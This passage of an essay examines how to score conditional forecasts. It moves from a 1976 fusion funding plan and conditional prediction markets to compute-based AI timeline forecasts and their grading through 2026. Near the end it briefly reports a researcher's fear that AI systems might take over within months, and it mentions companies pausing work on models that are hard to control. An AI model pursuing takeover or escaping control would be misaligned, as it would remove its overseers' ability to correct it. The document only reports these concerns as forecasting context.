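Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts made at various past dates for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from two kinds of simple formula. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total deployment doubles, which makes this an input-indexed forecast.

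The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often, and their middle estimates were closer to it, than those of the experts. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces.

Costs fell faster than the experts expected, and one possible reason is that governments and buyers put in more money than anyone had assumed. This is the opposite of the underfunding explanation for fusion. Missing research money cannot explain the faster fall, since less money should have slowed progress.

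An invented example shows how Wright's law could be used to test such a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects deployment to grow fourfold in ten years and costs to fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, which gives a forecast of 64 per cent of today's cost. Deployment instead grows sixteenfold and the cost falls to 35 per cent of today's, so the forecast was 83 per cent too high. With the actual deployment in the formula, the forecast becomes 41 per cent, which is only 17 per cent too high, so most of the error came from underestimating deployment.

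This record is doubtful evidence that experts are too pessimistic about fusion. Solar panels and wind turbines were already on sale when most of these forecasts were made, but nobody had a fusion plant to make cheaper. The researchers also caution, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a news release from an Italian climate research centre, that their technologies are correlated and their results come from a particular period. If one wave of climate policy lowered several of the costs together, the six technologies provide considerably fewer than six independent tests.

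The experts' overconfidence probably carries over to the 1976 plan. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the formulas did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of old technology forecasts often find actual values outside the experts' ranges. The 1976 planners gave single years for costing and at best a loose range in words.

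Cost forecasts may be more accurate if experts rate a technology's characteristics instead of estimating its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much builders must customise it for each site. Analysts then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies of that type. In a check against onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Fusion plants are among the most complex power stations, so the method would presumably project slow cost reductions for them.

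### Betting on a condition

A conditional prediction market applies the called-off rule with money at stake. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and they get their money back if the condition fails. The economist Robin Hanson describes the construction in his slides *Conditional Markets*. Suppose that in 1976 a contract paying $1 if Congress funds Logic III sells for 20 cents, and a contract paying $1 if Congress funds it and a DEMO runs by 1998 sells for 6 cents. The market's probability of a DEMO by 1998, given that funding, is 6/20, or 30 per cent.

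Such a market would have given the probability that the planners left out, as well as a probability for the funding. It would not have shown whether the 30 per cent was right, because everyone who had bet on the DEMO would have had a refund when Congress refused the money.

Hanson proposed in 1999 that governments and companies could use these prices to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. An organisation opens one market on each option and chooses the option whose price indicates the better result. According to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), the market on a rejected option shuts down because an outcome that depends on that option can never occur.

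The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that prices in conditional markets follow the evidential reading, when a decision-maker wants the causal one. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), also by Dynomight, set off a wider argument. For example, people who bet that a company's shares will be low if the board sacks its chief executive may simply think that boards do this when a company is in trouble.

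Hanson's usual answer was to let the market price alone determine the decision. Dynomight replies with a counterexample involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a sensible trader pays more for coin B, because if somebody finds out that B always lands heads, its price rises and the trader wins, and if somebody finds out that it always lands tails, its price falls and the trader gets a refund.

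Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and told traders the truth about coin B a day before closing. Before the announcement, traders had bid coin B far above coin A.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot fix the problem. Two traders can agree on everything that will happen if the market goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened if it had not. Any contract that refunds bets when the market is cancelled is worth the same to both of them, so nobody can tell from its price which of them is right. The underfunding explanation is a claim about this kind of cancelled case.

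Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in the coin markets are badly biased. He says the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then comes out, and someone uses it to decide. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing a decision just before making it, and splitting a long decision into steps, each with its own market and an option to wait. He has also suggested leaving a few decisions to chance. In his example in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, a policymaker rolls two dice and, on a double one, tosses a coin to settle the policy. Prices conditional on a double one are then free of the bias.

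*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that putting the market in charge does not help even then. In its example, a city considers building a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste half a billion dollars, but traders may think that a market would approve such a project only when the economy is strong. That belief raises the price of contracts that pay out if the city builds the bull, so the market approves it. Settling 5 per cent of decisions by coin toss would weaken this link between approval and a strong economy by only 5 per cent.

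The essay also describes the nearest thing to a field test. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain features if the company tested them. The low-priced contracts looked far too optimistic, because none of those features reached the required level of interest. The essay attributes this to the bias that Hanson and Dynomight dispute. It is at least as likely that the data recorded refunded bets as failures. Ford told the economists who studied the markets that it had never shown some of the features to customers, so it may have cancelled the bets on them.

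*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain kinds of decision market, a trader who knows everything and has no stake in the decision can still profit by manipulating the market to bring about the worse option.

Hanson's remedies look adequate for a decision made once, on a known day. Fusion funding is about the worst case for them because Congress votes the money every year, and between votes the laboratories publish results that both traders and legislators read. This cycle of prices, new results and decisions repeats for two decades. Running a market before each decision, as Hanson proposes, would mean about twenty markets for Logic III, and no government would decide a $15.5 billion programme at random.

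Prices are also least reliable when the condition is unlikely to be met. One commenter on Dynomight's essay conceded this, though they thought the markets might still pick the right option. Their example was a contract on a drastic cancer treatment that doctors would choose only after very unusual test results. A trader can buy it at almost no risk because a refund is nearly certain. A market on Logic III after about 1980 would have had the same problem, so a high price would have been weak support for the underfunding explanation.

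### What to write down in advance

All of these methods work better if the forecaster records the right information, most of which is easy to write down when making the forecast. The 1976 planners recorded more than most forecasters do. The table compares their plan with what a scorer would need.

| To write down | What the 1976 planners gave | What a scorer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The condition and how to measure it | Yearly budgets for each case, in FY1978 dollars | A named price index, and separate conditions for operations and construction |
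| Tolerance for partial fulfilment | None | For example, total spending within 10 per cent of the stated path |
| Probabilities | None | A chance for each date, and a chance that the money comes |
| Dated milestones | Dates for each large machine | Also the performance expected of each one, such as a value of Q by a given year |
| A date at an intermediate funding level | None between Logic I and Logic II | A date for a flat budget at about the current level |

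How far funding fell short of Logic II depends on the index used. The 1986 budget was 36 per cent of the Logic II budget by the Energy Department's index and 42 per cent by consumer prices.

Whether a missed forecast counts can depend on how large a spending shortfall the test tolerates. TFTR was due in the fiscal year in which total spending fell behind Logic II, and the shortfall was about 5 per cent at the end of that year. Under a strict rule, a defender of the forecast could argue that the condition had failed and that TFTR's late start should not count. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the condition held until the end of fiscal 1982, so the miss counts. The planners could have set the tolerance in one sentence in 1976, before anyone knew which side it would help.

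For larger shortfalls, a forecaster can say in advance what replaces the original date. For example, if the programme receives between 50 and 90 per cent of the money, the date might slip by a stated number of years. Below 50 per cent, only the funding forecast and the milestones already paid for would be scored.

A forecast should give probabilities for more than one date. Congress would have learned much more from "30 per cent by 1998, 60 per cent by 2005 and 10 per cent never, if the money comes" than from a reference path with optimistic and pessimistic alternatives. The planners would also have had to say how likely they thought each path was.

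A forecast's milestones should start early, while its condition is still likely to hold. They should include results as well as opening dates, so that neither side can later pick the target that suits it, as both can with TFTR.

The intermediate date would probably have helped most. Congress gave the programme close to $300 million a year in FY1978 dollars from fiscal 1979 to 1982, and level funding was an obvious possibility when the planners wrote. At that rate, the lines through their totals give a DEMO in 2045 or 2059. Nobody can score those dates yet, but a schedule for level funding would also have included a prototype reactor due decades earlier, and Congress's auditors could have checked progress towards it.

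## AI forecasts that depend on computing power

Like the 1976 plan, many AI forecasts give a date for a system with certain abilities, assuming a level of investment. In AI, the assumption is that developers keep buying more computing power. Forecasters usually call this "compute" and count it in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. Fusion's budget fell far below what its planners assumed, but AI companies have mostly spent what forecasters expected, and sometimes more. That makes AI forecasts easier to score, although the companies publish much less about their spending than Congress did about fusion funding.

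### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built the model that most later forecasts borrow from. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Training is the long calculation in which a system learns from data. Her model has four inputs:

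- the computation required, in FLOP, if developers trained the system with the methods of 2020
- the price of computation, in FLOP per dollar
- algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computation newer methods need for the same result
- willingness to spend, or the most that any developer would pay for one training run

The last three multiply together:

effective compute in a given year = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

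The forecast date is the year in which effective compute passes the requirement. Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took a range of guesses from biology. One was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, and another was the computation done by all animal brains over evolution. Others were the computation needed to train a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds, or much longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that she spread most of her probability over these guesses and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

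According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, with a median in the early 2050s. In a comparison with other forecasters' inputs, Rose Hadshar describes the model as giving the probability that the required computation is attainable, which is slightly different from the probability that somebody has built the system.

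Cotra gave the probabilities that the fusion planners left out. She also forecast the spending herself instead of leaving the amount for a sponsor to decide. Her forecast date was therefore not conditional on funding, and it would have been wrong if companies had refused to pay for larger training runs.

### Where the model went wrong

By 2026, Cotra's date looked much too late to most people who work on these forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, traces the error to the model's inputs. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Crox graded Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but most of the grades also apply to Cotra's version.

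| Input | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | Close to the measured rate | |
| FLOP per dollar | Close to the measured rate | |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Included |
| Compute in the largest run, growth per year | 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

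The two figures of 3.6 match by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, algorithms accounted for about three quarters of the error and the amount of compute for a quarter.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects the date. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times more, about the gap discussed in the retrospective, and that growth never slows.

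| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Year the requirement is reached |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Amount of compute corrected | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow once a single training run took about 1 per cent of a large economy's output. The strange anchors mattered less than critics thought, because raising the computing requirement tenfold delays the date by less than two years at the forecast rate of growth, and by about one year at the measured rate.

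Cotra had based the algorithmic figure mostly on one paper about image recognition, which found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, to match its performance. The computation required had therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal that nobody could measure yet. Later research found that the speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and training the most capable models turned out to be a hard task with a lot left to improve.

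She had warned readers that she had studied this input least. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed its weakness at the time, though he was more worried about the price of chips. Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model treated its growth rates as fixed numbers, which made it overconfident. He seems to have been right, since the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect.

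When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a vindication of the method because 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this is only agreement between forecasts. The AI whose arrival the model predicts does not exist, so although the corrected version has passed a test of its inputs, its main guess, the computation required, remains untested. Experience has ruled out the guess that a brain-sized network would only need to learn tasks lasting seconds to become transformative, since existing systems can already do most such tasks and are not transformative.

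Even so, re-running the forecast with actual inputs was far more informative for AI than for fusion, where the planners and their sceptics expected the same result. Cotra gave a specific growth rate for each input, and five years of data were enough to show which one was badly wrong.

### If compute grows more slowly

Other forecasters measure AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its simple extrapolation starts from OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years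 after o1 at that pace. METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow this growth somewhat, and extra investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

How much slower is the subject of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

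Y = F(A × C)

In the second, researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Now suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g. Then

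growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454, which means that ten times more training compute, with nothing else changed, would make the horizon about 2.8 times longer. They also quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that figure, ten times more of both training and experiment compute would make the horizon about 7.7 times longer, because the extra experiments would also improve the algorithms.

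The researchers tested whether ε is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly the same algorithms at several sizes. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families, and 95 per cent after correcting for the fact that Llama's developers trained all sizes on the same amount of text. The fit levels off a little at the largest sizes, which hints at diminishing returns. This is modest support, as the researchers admit, because there were only two families and most of the horizons were converted from scores on other tests.

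The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than on the trend. With diminishing returns, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

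A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown starts. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months, and after three years the growth of compute halves, so that each doubling takes 14 months. A milestone five doublings away still arrives on time, after 35 months. One eight doublings away takes 76 months instead of 56, and one twelve doublings away takes 132 instead of 84.

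The 1976 planners never supplied a rule for turning any path of spending into a forecast. Whitfill and colleagues published a formula and a web page where users can enter any path of compute or spending and get the matching path of time horizons. A forecast like this rarely has to be called off when money falls short, because it already covers that case.

The model also assumes that compute limits research on algorithms, so it excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. The researchers tested a milder departure from this assumption by adding human staff to the model. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so people make little difference. AI systems that do the work of researchers could make a much larger difference, because their numbers and skill can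 grow far faster than a company's staff. METR's 2025 paper predicted that this kind of automation would become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours.

Whitfill and colleagues also used the formula to estimate algorithmic progress. They took the growth of the horizon, subtracted the part that compute explains, and attributed the rest to algorithms. This gave a gain of about 3.5 times a year, close to Epoch's figure of 3.0. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 37 times a year, so algorithmic progress, the input that made Cotra's date wrong, is still very uncertain.

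Re-running an old forecast with this kind of figure for algorithmic progress risks circular reasoning. Forecasters can count budgets and chips before they see the result, but this figure is calculated from the result. A forecaster who put it back into the model would be bound to reproduce much of what happened, just as a fusion planner would if he worked out the programme's "effective funding" from the temperature of its plasma.

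### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario gave dates and numbers for many intermediate developments, so the group could grade its own predictions.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had companies reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October, taking about six months instead of two, so its pace was roughly a third. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the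 middle of 2025, but they reached only 74.5. OpenAI's yearly revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against the scenario's $18 billion. Overall, the group estimated that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

Compute was one of the categories, and it was mostly on pace. The graders scored this input separately from the outcomes but then averaged it into the total. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, and the group preferred to average the categories because it did not want compute to count for nearly half the result. Averaging all 15 predictions instead gave a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

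Including compute in the average was a reasonable choice for measuring how fast AI is moving. For scoring a conditional forecast, it would be better to leave compute out of the average and use it only to decide whether the condition held. If the seven compute predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53 per cent of the predicted pace for the overall mean to be 75 per cent. The scenario's inputs had largely arrived, but its outcomes were progressing at perhaps half the predicted speed, which counts against the scenario's view of how much progress a given amount of compute produces. The group could not blame underinvestment and did not try to. It wrote that most of its uncertainty lay in "what capability level a given amount of compute gets you".

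The grades also depend on what the forecasts are measured against. METR's time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error. The lowest grade went to uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this grade was low mostly because the group had changed its estimate of how large uplift had been at the start. Revising a starting estimate after the fact can raise or lower a grade substantially, and here it lowered the grade.

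In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the rise may reflect a change in what they graded. They dropped older predictions, including the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which had been far off. They also left out the compute budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they had too little data. The August grading depended more on outcomes and less on inputs than the February grading had.

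Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, including him, had underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

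Todd scores only outcomes, so his comparison cannot show whether forecasters misjudged the technology or the funding. Because revenue pays for compute, forecasters who expected too little revenue may also have expected too little compute. If they had recorded how much compute they assumed, a scorer could separate the two errors.

### Which compute, and who can count it

The fusion planners' forecasts depended on a yearly budget that Congress voted on in public. The condition in an AI forecast is vaguer, because developers use compute for at least three purposes: training the final model, running experiments to find out how to train it, and running finished models for customers (inference).

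Cotra's model uses the compute for one training run. Whitfill and colleagues count all the compute used for research and development, including both training and experiments, and in the version with diminishing returns they assume training uses a tenth of it. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 to train its best model. The next year it has 200 units and uses 190 for experiments and 10 for training. Its research compute has doubled, but its training compute has not grown. A forecast that assumes "compute doubles every year" could therefore be on track or void, depending on which measure is used.

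Something like this may have happened in 2025. The graders of AI 2027 judged that compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They said their uncertainty was extremely wide because companies keep these figures secret.

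Inference also makes these forecasts harder to score. Models such as o1 and o3 do better partly because they compute for longer while answering, and Astral Codex Ten's retrospective dates an upward bend in the time-horizon trend to this change, around 2024. Cotra's four inputs do not include computation at inference. One could argue that a forecast about training compute should not get credit for progress that came from inference, or that it should, because developers found another way to spend the same money.

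Outsiders have to estimate even the basic quantities. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch's data, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips it had used, what they cost and how much of the time they ran. Estimating seems harder still for closed models released in 2026. Halstead noted in August that the input series for the AI Futures Project's model had not been updated since December, and the group doubted that a single figure for training compute still determines what an AI model can do.

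| | 1976 fusion plan | AI forecasts that depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | A yearly federal budget | Growth in compute, variously defined |
| Did the input arrive? | No, it fell below every costed programme from fiscal 1980 | Mostly, and sometimes faster than expected |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, from published budgets | Only by rough estimate |
| What a different input would mean | Four costed programmes and no formula | A formula or a model that anyone can re-run |
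| First machine or result to score | About five years after publication | Within months |

On balance, the AI forecasts are easier to score than the fusion plan because the computing power they depend on arrived, whereas the planned fusion funding did not. Compute estimates are less exact than the funding record, but they are good enough if their error is small compared with the growth. Compute has grown several times over each year, so an estimate that is off by half still shows that the condition roughly held. It could not show whether growth had slowed by a fifth.

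The AI Futures Project has partly stopped relying on compute. Its August model also uses revenue and coding uplift to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. For a simplified version of the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to coding 20 times as fast. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

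These methods avoid the secrecy about compute, but most of the evidence on uplift comes from surveys of the companies' own staff. The simple version also leaves out compute, so a forecaster still needs the full model to estimate what would happen if the companies cut back.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In its August update, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". Until then, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed they didn't. The group thought conditional forecasts would be more informative than guessing how much slowing there would be.

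The fusion planners had made a similar choice when they left the budget to others. The new condition applies only to forecasts made after the group announced it. The AI 2027 scenario and the forecasts of early 2026 had no clear condition, so a reader should score them by their calendar dates. In April, for instance, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

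The condition was tested almost at once. On 18 August, two days after the date of the update, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

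The condition needs a tolerance, as the fusion budgets did, but the forecasters did not give one. Read literally, it could never hold, because developers always test their models, reserve some chips for customers and lose some time to caution. Under that reading, these pauses void every date in the August update, since the companies could have gone faster.

A pause excuses about as much lateness as it caused. If OpenAI stopped all its work for two weeks and no other company took the lead, an automated coder due in mid-2028 might come two weeks late, or somewhat later if restarting is slow. It would not explain an arrival in 2030. The forecast also concerns whichever company is ahead, so a pause at one company costs little if its rivals carry on. A scorer could sensibly treat the likely cases like this:

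| What happens | Treatment of the forecast |
|---|---|
| One company pauses some training for a few weeks | Keep it, and move the date by the length of the pause at most |
| One company stops for months while rivals continue | Keep the date |
| All the leading companies stop for a year, by law or agreement | Call off the later dates, and score everything due before the stop |
| A large training run fails, or new chips arrive late | Count the miss |
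| Investors lose interest and spending falls | Count the miss, unless the forecaster excluded this in advance |

The underfunding explanation could return in the case shown in the last row. The August update mentions government intervention as an example of what it excludes, but doesn't mention investors. If funding ran out in 2027 and no automated coder had appeared by 2032, a defender could say that progress had been slower than was technically feasible. That would be a poor excuse, because the group's model includes its own projections of compute, and forecasters who predict an input should be judged on that prediction too. But the wording allows the excuse, and the group could fix that now by adding one sentence.

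Pauses delay events, so they cannot explain a forecast that proves too late, such as one whose median date falls two years after an automated coder arrives. If forecasts were scored when events happened despite a slowdown but not when events failed to happen, forecasters would do best by predicting everything with certainty. Moving the forecast dates by a stated amount avoids this problem because every outcome gets a score. The August version of the group's model simulates the leading company's training run, partly to predict what would happen if a policy reduced the available compute, so it could be re-run with a real pause included.

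### Companies that stop when the results are alarming

If Congress funds fusion research only when the physics is going well, funded programmes will look more successful than funding alone would make them. AI pauses could bias the record the other way, because companies are most likely to pause when their models become unexpectedly capable and hard to control.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If no company pauses, an automated coder arrives by a given date in 80 per cent of fast cases and 10 per cent of slow ones, or 45 per cent overall. Suppose also that companies pause in 80 per cent of the fast cases and 20 per cent of the slow ones. Only one in five of the remaining cases is fast, so the automated coder arrives on time in 24 per cent of them. The called-off rule scores only these remaining cases, so a forecaster who correctly says 45 per cent about what is technically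 feasible will look too optimistic, and one who says 24 per cent would score better on average.

The percentages are invented, but under the AI Futures Project's wording, the first number is clearly the right one. Its condition concerns what technology allows, so a scorer who kept only the undisturbed cases would be measuring something else. The resulting bias is small as long as pauses last weeks, but it would be severe after a long pause, because the scorer would be excluding the cases that supported the forecasters.

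### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November the group sharply changed its forecast dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their models had given at most a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November.

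The group now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones with no AI. The group put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Simple extrapolations gave a date for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027.

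A slowdown cannot explain this miss, because progress was faster than the model predicted even though some of the leading companies had paused work that autumn. Lifland and colleagues treated the miss as a failure of their model and looked for causes, but reached no firm conclusion. Their response compares favorably with that of the experts in Tetlock's study, though forecasters who have long warned of fast progress may find it easier to admit underestimating progress than overestimating it.

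The size of the August model's error depends on METR's estimate, which is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, AI alone sped up progress by about 1.2 to 2.4 times. At the low end, the August model may have been nearly right. Whitfill and colleagues' formula assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. If AI labour is already speeding up progress by anything like 1.7 times, that assumption has begun to fail, and their delays of four to seven years would be too long. An outsider cannot confirm this without knowing how fast Anthropic's compute grew over the same months.

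The November forecast also has a better condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A year-long stop by the whole industry would clearly break it, while a two-week pause would not. "Substantial" still needs a number, but "deliberate" helps because failed training runs, and probably a fall in investment, can't then be used to excuse a missed forecast.

The same authors urged the companies to bring about that slowdown. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they did not think the companies could make a superhuman researcher safe in time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he also wanted a pause until safety and security were much better. Unlike the fusion planners, who hoped their sponsor would meet the condition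 in their forecast, these forecasters hope the condition in theirs will not be met.

A long pause would leave the 2027 dates without a score, and critics could say that the danger had never been real. The forecasters could fairly answer that the dates were void, but not that the pause had prevented a superhuman researcher in 2027, just as fusion's supporters cannot claim that funding the 1976 plan would have produced a plant in 1998. Whatever happened before the pause would still count, including the speed of progress in the first months of 2027, when the filtered model's median falls.
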